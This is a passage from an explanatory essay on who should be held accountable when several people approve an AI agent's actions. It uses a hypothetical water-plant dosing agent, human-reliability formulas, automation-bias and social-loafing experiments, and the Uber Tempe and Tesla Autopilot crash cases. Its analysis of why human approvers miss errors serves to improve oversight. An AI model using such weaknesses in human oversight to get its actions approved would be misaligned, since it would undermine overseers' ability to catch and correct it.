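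The crucial assumption is that the employer dislikes punishing someone who is not really responsible. A member is really responsible only if he caused the failure and could have been expected to avoid it. Li and Schnedler give the example of Robert, who leaves work without submitting a report that his colleague Linda has prepared. Linda could fix this only by missing an important client meeting. If she goes to the meeting, both have caused the failure, but only Robert is really responsible, because nobody could expect Linda to miss the meeting.

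Suppose first that the employer declares the whole team responsible, and that any member could persuade the others to help. The first member to get a turn can skip it without causing failure, because someone else may still take charge. Only the last member can really be responsible, and the employer doesn't know who was last. In a team of three, each member has at most a one-in-three chance of having been last.

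Suppose each member has been promised a $10,000 bonus, and the employer would pay $25,000 to avoid punishing an innocent person. Withholding one bonus saves $10,000 but carries at least a two-in-three chance of punishing the wrong person, which is as bad for the employer as losing about $16,700. So she pays everyone. The members foresee this, so none takes charge. Li and Schnedler call this reputation free riding.

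Naming one member solves the problem if the employer cannot punish anyone else. The others then have no reason to take charge, though they will help if asked. The named member knows that nobody will step in for him, and the employer knows whom to blame, so her threat to withhold his bonus is credible. If she could still punish the others, naming him would achieve nothing, because it would again be unclear who should have acted.

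This is the best formal argument for transferred accountability, because it gives a reason to release the others as well as to name someone. But an employer who doesn't mind punishing innocent people can use Holmström's remedy instead. Naming someone fails if he cannot get the others to help, and it is unnecessary if only one person has the influence to get that help. The paper is theoretical and does not test whether real employers behave this way.

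The argument for releasing everyone but one also depends heavily on the employer seeing only the result. If the water plant's records show that nobody tested the sensor and that the operator approved an absurd number, the regulator can identify two separate failures without guessing who should have taken charge. Better records therefore weaken the argument. Skyguide's managers also learned that a company can't promise immunity on behalf of a court or a regulator.

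Li and Schnedler's definition of real responsibility also allows at most one member to be really responsible for a failure, a limit that Zimmerman and Kaiserman would reject. That member is sometimes the director rather than the operator. If the operator could not have been expected to notice the bad sensor, the director is really responsible, because accepting the sensor made the failure inevitable.

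### When transfer to the operator works

If one person bears the whole loss, she has the full incentive to prevent it, and the total she pays does not exceed the harm. So it makes sense to place the loss on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Dillbary describes a $100 accident that a gas supplier could prevent with a $60 detector and a restaurant owner could prevent with a $70 fire extinguisher. If they split the loss, each expects to pay only $50, so neither takes the precaution. He reports that Landes and Posner would let the restaurant owner recover the full loss from the supplier, who then buys the detector.

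The operator is sometimes in the gas supplier's position. If the agent proposes a hundred times the usual dose, she can notice it in seconds, while the supervisor would have to watch her screen all day to catch it. If she alone is accountable for such commands, everyone knows whose job it is to check them. This arrangement works because she can see the dose and stop the pumps.

But if the fault is in the sensor, the operator can find it only by stopping the pumps and commissioning her own test for $100,000. She won't spend that much to avoid an expected loss of $45,000. The director could have tested the sensor for $20,000, but the transfer has released her, so she no longer saves anything by testing it. As a result, nobody tests the sensor, even though the operator bears the entire $9 million risk.

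The result is worse if the operator has no power to refuse, because her check then cannot change the chance of a wrong dose. The benefit of checking is 0 × $9 million, or $0, so no penalty, however large, would make the check worthwhile.

The operator may also be unable to pay. If she has $200,000, she can lose no more than that, and a check that cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points saves her only $1,000. She would need to have $4 million at stake before the $20,000 check paid for itself. Dismissal and disgrace add to her losses, but few people would value a job at $4 million. The incentive models also leave out conscience. An operator may check carefully because she doesn't want to poison anyone, but that care doesn't come from the transfer of accountability.

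When an operator has too little money to cover a loss, the usual answer is to make her employer liable as well. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* lists this among the reasons for joint liability, since one wrongdoer may act as another's insurer. This depends on the employer having enough money. Kornhauser and Revesz show that if one of two parties cannot pay, joint liability makes the other more careful if it is rich, but can make it stop taking care if it is poorer. Suppose the company that built the water plant's agent is bankrupt, and the plant's owner could pay $4 million but not $9 million. The owner might take care to avoid a bill for its own share, but stop taking care when it faces the whole loss, because it expects to go bankrupt either way.

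## Whether extra approvers catch more errors

Three approvers who each have every reason to be careful can still miss the same wrong dose. Suppose each of them, checking alone, would miss one wrong dose in ten. If their misses are unrelated, all three will miss only one in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001), which is why concurrent accountability should let fewer errors through. But if whatever misleads the director also misleads the supervisor and the operator, one wrong dose in ten will still reach the pumps with all three signatures.

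### How much a second and a third check are worth

Analysts who estimate the risk of nuclear accidents have formulas for the cases in between. Swain and Guttmann published them in 1983 in their *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, as part of a method called THERP. The formulas use five levels of dependence, the degree to which one checker's miss makes the next checker's miss more likely. In these formulas, *N* is the probability that a checker misses an error when nobody else influences her.

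| Dependence | Chance of a miss after the previous checker missed | The same chance if *N* = 0.1 | Chance that all three approvers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *N* | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.145 | 0.002 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.229 | 0.005 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.55 | 0.030 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The last column is the first approver's chance of a miss multiplied by the figure in the third column, once for each later approver. With high dependence, this gives 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.030, about thirty times the figure for independent approvers.

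Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five formulas are versions of one. If *D* is the degree of dependence, the chance of a miss after a miss is:

*D* + (1 − *D*) × *N*

*D* is 0 for no dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete. With high dependence, the second checker in effect repeats the first one's miss half the time and checks independently the other half.

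A highly dependent checker therefore misses at least half of the errors that got past the person before her, however skilled she is. If the plant trains its operator until her own *N* falls from 0.1 to 0.01, her chance of repeating the supervisor's miss falls only from 0.55 to 0.505. Without that training, reducing the dependence between them from high to low would cut it from 0.55 to 0.145. Adding people is an inefficient substitute, since it would take nine highly dependent approvers to do better than three independent ones.

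The formulas are more useful for comparisons like these than for predicting how many wrong doses a real plant would miss. Swain and Guttmann documented no technical basis for the values 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2, and they recommended that others revise them as data came in. Yang and Park point out that analysts still use the original values more than forty years later. Yang and Park's own preliminary estimates of *D*, from students starting up a simulated reactor, range from about 20 percent to 100 percent, but each depends on only one or two runs in which two actions both failed. The estimates also concern successive actions by one operator, so they are little help in judging how well one person checks another.

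Swain and Guttmann thought that complete independence between a worker and the person checking the work would be very unusual. They expected dependence to be higher when the two people have similar training, status and responsibility, and when their tasks are close together in time and place. Dependence can also be negative, because a rival may look harder for a colleague's mistakes. They left negative dependence out of their formulas because people at nuclear plants usually cooperate.

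### Why people check less when someone else is checking

The formulas treat *N* as fixed, but people may become less careful when they know that someone else is also checking. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when working in a group than when working alone. It resembles free riding in economic models, except that people can loaf without having worked out that it benefits them.

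Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments on whether a second person helps catch errors. Participants monitored and cross-checked an automated system, alone or with a partner, while handling other tasks. Cymek told some of the paired participants that only the team's performance would count, and led the rest to expect feedback on their individual performance.

Participants who worked in pairs and expected only a team evaluation made significantly fewer cross-checks than those working alone and found 25 percent fewer automation failures. Even with both partners' detections combined, the pairs did no better than one person. When participants expected individual feedback, each performed about as well as someone working alone, and the pairs did better than one person.

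In the water-plant example, the 25 percent drop is enough to cancel the benefit of a second approver, even if neither operator influences what the other sees. An operator who finds 90 percent of wrong doses alone would find 67.5 percent with a partner and miss 32.5 percent. If the partners' misses are otherwise unrelated, both would miss the same wrong dose about 10.6 percent of the time (0.325 × 0.325), slightly more than the 10 percent that one operator working alone would miss.

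*Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* found a similar pattern with three groups. Participants who believed a crewmate was monitoring the same system cross-checked it less than the others and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. The effect was smaller among participants who expected the experimenters to track their individual performance and report it to them.

Individual feedback resembles the concurrent model, because each person has to face the results of her own checking. A team evaluation is closer to dividing responsibility among the approvers. Cymek's results suggest that having two approvers is worthwhile if each answers for her own work, but may help little if they answer only as a team. But feedback after a laboratory task is a very mild form of accountability, so it doesn't show how people behave when an inquiry might take place years later or lead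 to the loss of their licence.

The partners in Cymek's study also worked in parallel, whereas the operator at the water plant sees a command that two other people have already approved, which gives her another reason to check it less carefully.

### Relying on the machine as well as on colleagues

When an AI agent proposes a dose, the approvers receive its opinion first. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing other information. In *Automation*, a report for NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error that can result. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid failed to point it out. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's advice without verifying it or despite contradictory information.

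Skitka first measured how much the aid itself contributed to errors. Eighty students performed a simulated flying task in which they kept a symbol on a moving target, watched gauges and noted when they passed points on a map. Half of them had an aid that prompted them to respond to events. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students using it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave wrong advice, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average, although they knew the aid could be wrong and their gauges were always right.

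Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for the others. But some of them felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring. In a sense, they had transferred the duty to a machine that nobody could hold accountable, and they made more errors of both kinds.

A second experiment tested whether another person would help. Skitka assigned 144 students to 48 two-person crews and 48 one-person crews, all with the same kind of unreliable aid. In the pairs, both students were responsible for monitoring the system. One also flew and pressed the buttons, while the other worked through multiplication problems that stood in for a copilot's other duties. Overall, the crews averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of a possible six of each, and crew size made no significant difference to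 either.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also conclude in their journal article that teams and people working alone were equally likely to make these errors. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to fix automation bias by adding an approver. However, the second student had sums to do and no button of her own, so she was more like a busy assistant than an approver with a veto.

The crew experiment also compared three kinds of training. Telling students that they must verify the aid's advice did not significantly reduce their commission errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen. Explaining automation bias and the errors it causes worked better, and students who received that training made an average of 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.84 after the normal training. It did not reduce omission errors. This makes some sense, because an instruction to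 verify advice is little help when the aid gives none.

A companion study at NASA Ames found that automation bias persisted in two-person crews of pilots. It had no comparison group of pilots working alone, so it can't show whether the second pilot helped.

### Which experiments varied accountability

Mosier, Skitka and Heers varied accountability in simulated flights with pilots of modern airliners. Holding pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they analysed the data afterwards. Feeling accountable may have made these pilots more careful, but pilots who were already careful may also have been more likely to feel accountable.

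In a separate experiment, published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000, participants showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

| Study | Did it vary the number of people? | Did it vary accountability? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Redundant Automation Monitoring* | Yes | Yes, through individual feedback | Teams beat individuals only with individual feedback |
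| *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* | Yes | Yes, through individual feedback | Feedback reduced loafing |
| Skitka, crew experiment | Yes | No | Crew size had no significant effect |
| Mosier and colleagues | No | Yes | Imposed accountability had no significant effect |

None of the four studies released an earlier checker from responsibility when a later one approved, so none directly compares the concurrent and transferred models. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* comes closest, because some of its participants worked alone, with nobody to share the task, as an operator would under the transferred model. Pairs who expected individual feedback did better than participants working alone, which is the best experimental evidence here for keeping more than one person accountable.

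The participants also had an easier job than many people who approve an AI agent's actions. Skitka's students could catch every error by looking at gauges that never failed, whereas the water plant's operator has a number from an untested sensor. Gaube and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the conditions for effective human oversight of AI "are yet to be understood". The older experiments are useful evidence about how people share a monitoring task, but they don't measure the error rate of people supervising today's agents.

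Mosier and colleagues also found that when the pilots explained their decisions, they tended to remember cues they had expected to see but that had not been there. An approver questioned after an accident may likewise sincerely say that the reading on her screen looked normal when there was no reading. A record made at the time is therefore better evidence of what she checked than her memory.

### Trusting the previous signature

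Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a patient. The safety consultancy Human Reliability (2024) reports that Westbrook and colleagues (2021) found over 90 percent compliance with mandatory double-checking, but that truly independent checks were rare, at about 1 percent.

A nurse's second check of a dose is independent if she works out the dose herself before comparing answers. If a colleague shows her the syringe and says "five millilitres, as prescribed", she may only look for signs that this is right. Human Reliability warns that such priming can cause confirmation bias and reduce the number of errors people detect. An auditor counting signatures would record both kinds of check as complete.

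Nurses are not always at fault when a second check isn't done properly. In focus groups with intensive-care nurses, Milic and colleagues (2023) found that a ward's layout could make it hard to find a second checker. Computer systems also hindered checking, other work competed for the nurses' attention, and routine made them complacent. Holding both nurses accountable doesn't make a second checker easier to find.

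Risk analysts now allow for trust of this kind. SPAR-H, a later method that adapts THERP, has a rule for a series of people checking the same work. In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, Whaley and Kelly (2012) say analysts should treat the second checker as at least moderately dependent, and the third or fourth as at least highly dependent, unless they can document a good reason not to. If the first checker is independent and *N* is 0.1, the chance that all three checkers miss an error is at least 0.1 × 0.229 × 0.55 ≈ 0.013, about thirteen times the figure for three independent checkers.

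The rule covers checkers who stand over an operator's shoulder, particularly if they know and trust the operator and don't use a form. It doesn't automatically apply to approvers in different rooms. But people who work separately may still make the same mistake. Whaley and Kelly note that an organisation's culture can give different crews the same mistaken view of a situation, even when their shifts are far apart.

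### Sharing the same wrong information

Approvers can make the same mistake even if they don't trust one another. If a sensor at a water plant reads too low, every approver may calculate the dose correctly from that reading and still approve too much chlorine.

Swain and Guttmann illustrate the problem with a tax return. Someone who adds a column of figures twice in the same direction may well repeat a mistake. Adding in the opposite direction the second time makes the check more independent, but a badly written 3 may still look like an 8. Waiting a day and starting again without the old calculations makes the arithmetic almost independent. Even then, the taxpayer will probably misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

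At the Hyatt, the technician who asked about the new rods got the answer from Duncan, who had already approved them. Any check that relied on his answer would repeat his mistake. A calculation by someone who had not heard his answer would have been much more useful than another approval.

### Sagan's argument that redundancy can reduce safety

In a 2004 article on guarding nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding back-ups can make a dangerous system less safe, for three reasons. Extra people or parts can introduce failures of their own, as when an additional guard is working with the thieves. People may shirk because they know others are on duty. And managers who feel protected may take more risks.

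Cymek's experiments only partly support the claim about shirking. Her teams without individual feedback did no better than one person, so adding the second person wasted money but wasn't dangerous.

The argument that extra approvers encourage risk-taking is more worrying. Suppose the agent proposes 100 wrong doses a year and a single approver misses ten of them. The plant adds two approvers, and its manager assumes that the three miss errors independently. He therefore relaxes the agent's limits, and it starts to propose 1,000 wrong doses a year. He expects only one to get through (1,000 × 0.1³). If dependence is high, about thirty get through, three times as many as before he added the approvers.

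Extra approvers can also stop things that should go ahead. If each of three approvers independently refuses 2 percent of correct doses, the plant will refuse about 5.9 percent of them (1 − 0.98³). Refusing a correct dose can be unsafe, since water without enough chlorine can make people ill. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can introduce its own errors and biases.

Sagan's argument is a good reason not to measure safety by the number of signatures. It is a less convincing reason to have only one approver, because the plant can reduce how much approvers depend on one another.

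### Separate evidence and separate questions

Whaley and Kelly argue that dependence comes from a mistaken view of the situation that persists from one action to the next. New information from any source can break this dependence if it is strong enough to change people's minds.

One example is a nuclear plant that was shut down when a relief valve opened and stayed open. About 2,000 gallons of water drained from the reactor's cooling system in the 17 minutes before the operators stopped the leak. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then assessed how close the plant had come to damaging the reactor core. It considered what would have happened if the operators had not believed that the water level was falling, and whether they would also have failed to pump in more water during the next 70 minutes.

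Whaley and Kelly think the first failure would not have made the second more likely. As the water fell further, the cooling pumps would have begun to run badly and set off alarms, forcing the operators to think again. New evidence could therefore have given the plant an independent check even with the same people in the control room throughout. But operators can also explain the alarms away, in which case their later decisions depend just as much on their first mistake.

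At the water plant, the operator could measure the chlorine in a sample by hand instead of relying on the sensor. If the director misses one bad sensor in ten and the operator's test misses one in ten for unrelated reasons, both will miss only one in a hundred. The operator could also estimate the dose before seeing the agent's figure, as a nurse does in an independent double check.

Approvers who answer separate questions can together catch a wider range of faults than approvers who all answer the same one. Gaube and colleagues describe three kinds of oversight: correcting single outputs as they appear, looking for problems across many outputs, and enforcing legal and contractual requirements. People with these different jobs are less likely to share one mistaken view. But if only the director can tell whether the sensor works, one bad sensor in ten still gets through, however well the others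 answer their own questions.

The plant therefore needs to decide which errors are serious enough for two people to look for, and give those two people different evidence. To catch a bad sensor, the director might use a calibration test and the operator a hand-measured sample. Testing by hand before every command would defeat the purpose of having an agent, so the plant might require it only at the start of a shift and before any unusually large dose.

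## Who gets blamed in practice: the operator or those who approved

If a wrong dose gets past every check at the water plant, people will probably question the operator first. Her name is on the last command and she was in the control room, whereas the director approved the sensor months earlier. If people question only her, accountability has transferred to her by default.

### How an operator becomes a moral crumple zone

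Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can end up taking the blame for a failure while everyone else goes on regarding the system as sound. The operator then protects the technology much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash.

Operators have only part of the control over an automated system, because designers, managers and regulators also shape what it does. The rules on responsibility rarely change to reflect this. US regulations, for example, make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating an aircraft, even if the autopilot flies most of the journey.

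Automation leaves the operator with the hardest part of the work. An autopilot handles routine flying and hands over in an emergency, when the pilot is out of practice and has little time to work out what is wrong. Certification can hide this problem, because an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When a handover goes badly, by that standard only the pilot can have failed. News coverage soon after an accident tends to reinforce this impression.

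Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct gauge of the cooling water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident primarily to human error in a front-page headline. Yet the plant's managers had known for weeks about a pipe that kept clogging and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

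In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, and the pilots had to take over from the autopilot. One of them raised the nose, although pilots recover from a stall by lowering it. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the nose was at its highest, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. It resumed each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators listed the aircraft's feedback to the crew and the crew's training among the causes, but American news outlets led with the pilots' mistakes. Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor because of icing, but this aircraft still had the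 old ones.

The operators made serious mistakes in both accidents, and Elish does not deny it. She objects that other people with at least as much influence over the outcome received much less attention.

Elish also gives an example in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The display showed that the machine had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She therefore expects crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated it properly.

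These cases show that operators can take more than their share of the blame, but they do not show how often this happens. Elish chose them to illustrate an idea, and she studied public perceptions, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability.

### How a rule meant to protect people can shift accountability

Governments may produce the same result by requiring a person to check an algorithm's decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

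Green first argues that people are bad at this kind of oversight. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges do overrule algorithms that assess defendants' risk, but often to detain people the algorithm would have released, and their overrides are harsher when the defendant is Black.

If reviewers cannot reliably catch errors, a rule that relies on them gives false reassurance. An agency can adopt a poor algorithm and point to the reviewer as the safeguard. When the algorithm makes a mistake, the reviewer appears to be at fault, although she neither designed the system nor chose to use it. When it works, the agency's leaders and the vendor can take credit. Austria's public employment service, for example, praised an algorithm for its objectivity and precision, but answered public criticism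 by calling it merely a "second opinion" for staff to review.

Green's main example of blame moving downwards is a case in Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. He had also admitted the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Because the chief and the vendors chose to put such a system into use, Green holds them more responsible for the arrest than the officers.

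The 96 percent figure also counts against the officers. If they knew that almost every match was wrong, relying on one was careless. If nobody had told them, they have a much better excuse and the chief has more to explain. Either way, the chief has to answer for approving the system.

Green's evidence on how well people can oversee algorithms is much broader than his evidence that oversight rules shift accountability. His evidence for that shift comes largely from a few cases. He does not compare agencies with and without such rules, and the Detroit chief might have blamed his detective even without one. The argument is strongest against rules that make a reviewer responsible without saying what her superiors remain responsible for. A rule can require a reviewer and still hold the agency's leaders accountable for adopting the algorithm. Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing,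 with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it, which would at least create a record of who approved what.

### Whom people blame when they know who decided

The public does not always blame whoever was closest to the accident. In *Allocating Moral Responsibility to Multiple Agents*, Gantman, Sternisko and colleagues gave 144 people a description of an oil spill modelled on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, with invented company names. One company had made all the decisions about installing a faulty rig, another had installed it and a third owned it. Participants rated each company's blame from 0 to 100, and later divided 100 percent of the blame among the three.

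| Company's role | Average blame, rated separately | Share of a fixed 100 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Made the decisions | 78.8 | 44 |
| Installed the rig | 60.8 | 32 |
| Owned the rig | 46.5 | 22 |

The separate ratings add up to about 186, so participants did not treat blame as a fixed amount unless the researchers told them to, which fits the concurrent model. The result is less clear evidence that people blame those who decide more than those who carry out the decision, because the company that made the early decisions also had the last chance to stop the spill and failed to trigger a fail-safe that would have prevented it.

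A later experiment avoided this problem. In its scenario, a company's chairman devised a profitable programme and decided to go ahead with it, and the vice president planned it and carried it out. Among 164 participants, those who read that the programme harmed the environment gave the chairman an average responsibility score of 73 and the vice president 64. In an earlier version with 56 participants, the scores were 78 and 77. People therefore seem to hold the person who makes a harmful decision somewhat more responsible than the person who carries it out, though they hold both responsible.

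People also consider whether someone could have changed the result. In *Spreading the blame* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2010), 69 people each joined three computer players in a game of counting triangles in a diagram. Under one rule, a team lost if any player's count was off by more than two. Under another, it lost only if nobody got the count exactly right. A third rule added the team's errors together. After each round, participants saw everyone's answers and rated each player's responsibility.

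Participants' ratings depended on the rule as well as on the size of each player's error. Chockler and Halpern's measure, which counts the other changes needed to make a player's answer decisive, had a median correlation of 0.61 with the ratings, compared with 0.42 for a model based only on error size. If people judge approvers the same way, they will hold an operator less responsible when her refusal could not have stopped the dose.

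Operators seem to judge themselves similarly. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone in ten critical situations. The screen always showed six possible actions, but a support system let some participants choose any of them and limited others to four, two or one. Participants could also reject every action. In the last situation, every available action led to a crash, so everyone experienced a failure.

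Participants overseeing a drone felt less responsible, and less able to affect what happened, if they could select only one action than if they had two, four or six options. There was no significant difference among the groups with two, four and six options. The group with one option also made the most accurate decisions in the earlier rounds, because the system had left only the right action selectable.

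The water plant's operator can only approve or reject one proposed dose, so her position is much like that of the people with one option. In the drone experiment, participants rejected everything in less than 2 percent of decisions, probably because doing so would not have solved the problem. The study measured only how responsible people felt, and an employer or a prosecutor may take a very different view of an operator who felt she had no choice.

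### Why courts and employers may judge differently

The researchers told participants in these experiments who had decided what. After a real accident, the operator's conduct is usually the easiest to see, but it can take months to find out who approved a sensor or switched off a safety feature.

An employer also has an interest in who gets blamed. When the Detroit chief judged his officers' work, he was in effect also judging his own decision to let them use the system. A company that dismisses an operator for carelessness can avoid asking why it put her in a job that nobody could do well.

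Prosecutors must prove what a particular defendant did or knew, and the *Herald of Free Enterprise* prosecution failed because it could not do so. A glance at a phone is easier to prove than negligence spread across several departments. A civil jury can divide responsibility between a person and a company, which allows a less one-sided result. The experiments did not test any of these explanations.

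### Two deaths and two results

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Within days, television stations repeatedly showed footage of the driver looking down just before the crash. Elish recounts that the local police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, and that he did not rule out charges against the driver.

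Two months later, a preliminary report by federal accident investigators described failures in the car's software, which had not recognised the pedestrian as a person. Uber's system also disabled the Volvo's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Police meanwhile came to suspect that the driver had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors eventually charged the driver but not Uber, although investigators had criticised the company's safety management.

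The second death happened in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a system that can steer and control speed but requires the driver to supervise it. He had pressed the accelerator to reach 62 miles per hour, above Autopilot's limit of 45 on that road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

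The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out evidence against both the driver, McGee, and Tesla. McGee admitted that he had not been looking and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. He knew he remained responsible for driving. But the car detected the stop sign, the parked vehicle and a pedestrian without sounding an alarm or braking. Tesla stated in its manual that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet let drivers use it on the road where McGee crashed.

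Tesla also had a record that its system had given McGee 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months. He often got round them by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. Tesla did not give him extra training or significantly restrict his use of the feature.

In August 2025 a jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The judgment required Tesla to pay more than $42 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

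| | Tempe | Key Largo |
|---|---|---|
| Person at the wheel | A safety driver whose job was to monitor a test car | The car's owner |
| What the company had done | Disabled the Volvo's automatic braking while its own software was driving | Allowed Autopilot on an unsuitable road and recorded 23 strikeouts without significantly restricting its use |
| Type of case | Criminal | Civil |
| Result | Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber | The jury found the driver 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent |

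The jury's percentages of responsibility add up to 100, so a larger share for McGee meant a smaller one for Tesla. The punitive damages, however, punish Tesla for its own conduct, and McGee's larger share did not protect it from them. A company found one-third responsible for a death may therefore still owe large punitive damages.

In the Uber case, only the safety driver faced a criminal court, though investigators publicly criticized the company. In the Florida case, the inquiry into the company continued even though the driver admitted he had been careless. This difference does not show that juries are fairer than prosecutors, because a criminal charge and a claim for damages require different proof.

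The Florida verdict is not yet final. Tesla asked the trial court in August 2025 to set it aside, calling McGee the "sole cause" of the injuries (Tesla, 2025). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In September the plaintiffs argued that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety and that the car was defective (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict in November (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

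### When the operator had the last clear chance

Blaming the operator is sometimes right, because the operator may have had the last clear chance to prevent the harm and neglected to take it. McGee would have had an unobstructed view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which gave him about 11 seconds at 62 miles per hour. Looking up would have taken no effort. Both sides accepted that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash.

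Another concern is that drivers may pay less attention if they can blame the car. *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (Kang, 2026) reports that a manufacturers' trade association told the appeals court the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving. The argument has some force, since people also use phones in cars without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it.

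Tesla's best chances to prevent the crash came before the last five seconds. It could have kept Autopilot off that road, or restricted McGee's use of it after his tenth strikeout. His failure to look up is a good reason to hold him accountable, but it does not explain why Tesla let him keep using Autopilot this way.

To tell whether an operator neglected a last chance to intervene or was a crumple zone, investigators need to know what she could see at the time, what she could do about it and how long she had.

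| Case | What the operator could see | What the operator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | A display that said no dose had been delivered | Almost nothing until patients reported pain |
| Three Mile Island | Many alarms and a misleading water level | Leave the pumps on, if the readings had shown the need |
| Air France | Stall warnings that stopped and restarted misleadingly | Lower the nose, with several minutes to recover |
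| Tempe | The road ahead, if she looked up | Brake |
| Key Largo | A clear view of the junction, if he looked up | Brake |

The Therac-25 technicians had no real chance to prevent the overdoses, while McGee had an obvious chance to prevent his crash. The Air France pilots are harder to judge because they had enough time and the right controls but received confusing signals.

Comparing an operator with other competent people in the same job also helps in assigning blame. If most trained operators would have missed the error, the job itself is probably at fault. Automation bias makes such misses likely in some monitoring jobs, and Elish questions whether a safety driver's role is reasonable. In the Florida case, the two sides disputed whether drivers with Autopilot are distracted more often than drivers without it. A reliable comparison of the two groups would have been better evidence than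 either side's account of McGee's character.

Investigators should then ask separately what the people above the operator knew and did, since both she and her superiors can neglect a real chance to prevent an accident. The Tempe driver was accountable for looking away from the road regardless of what Uber did. Her case resembles a crumple zone because she faced charges and Uber did not, although Uber had disabled the automatic braking that could have made up for her inattention. In the Überlingen and Hyatt Regency cases, by contrast, the authorities pursued people who had made their mistakes well before the disaster.

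The water plant could collect much of this evidence in advance. It should log what was on the operator's screen, how long she had to decide, and what warnings the director had received about the sensor. It should also record how often operators reject a dose and what happens when they do. If the supervisor reprimands them for every delay, they are much less free to reject a dose than the reject button makes it seem.

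## How AI law and AI companies assign accountability across layers

A water plant in the European Union that lets an AI agent set its chlorine doses will have to comply with the EU AI Act, the main EU law on artificial intelligence. The Act's most demanding rules are for "high-risk" systems, which include safety components used in supplying water. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Under the amended Act, a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, so a dosing agent probably qualifies.

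The Act divides most duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. Here the provider is the company that built the agent, and the deployer is the company that owns the plant.

### Separate duties for the provider and the deployer

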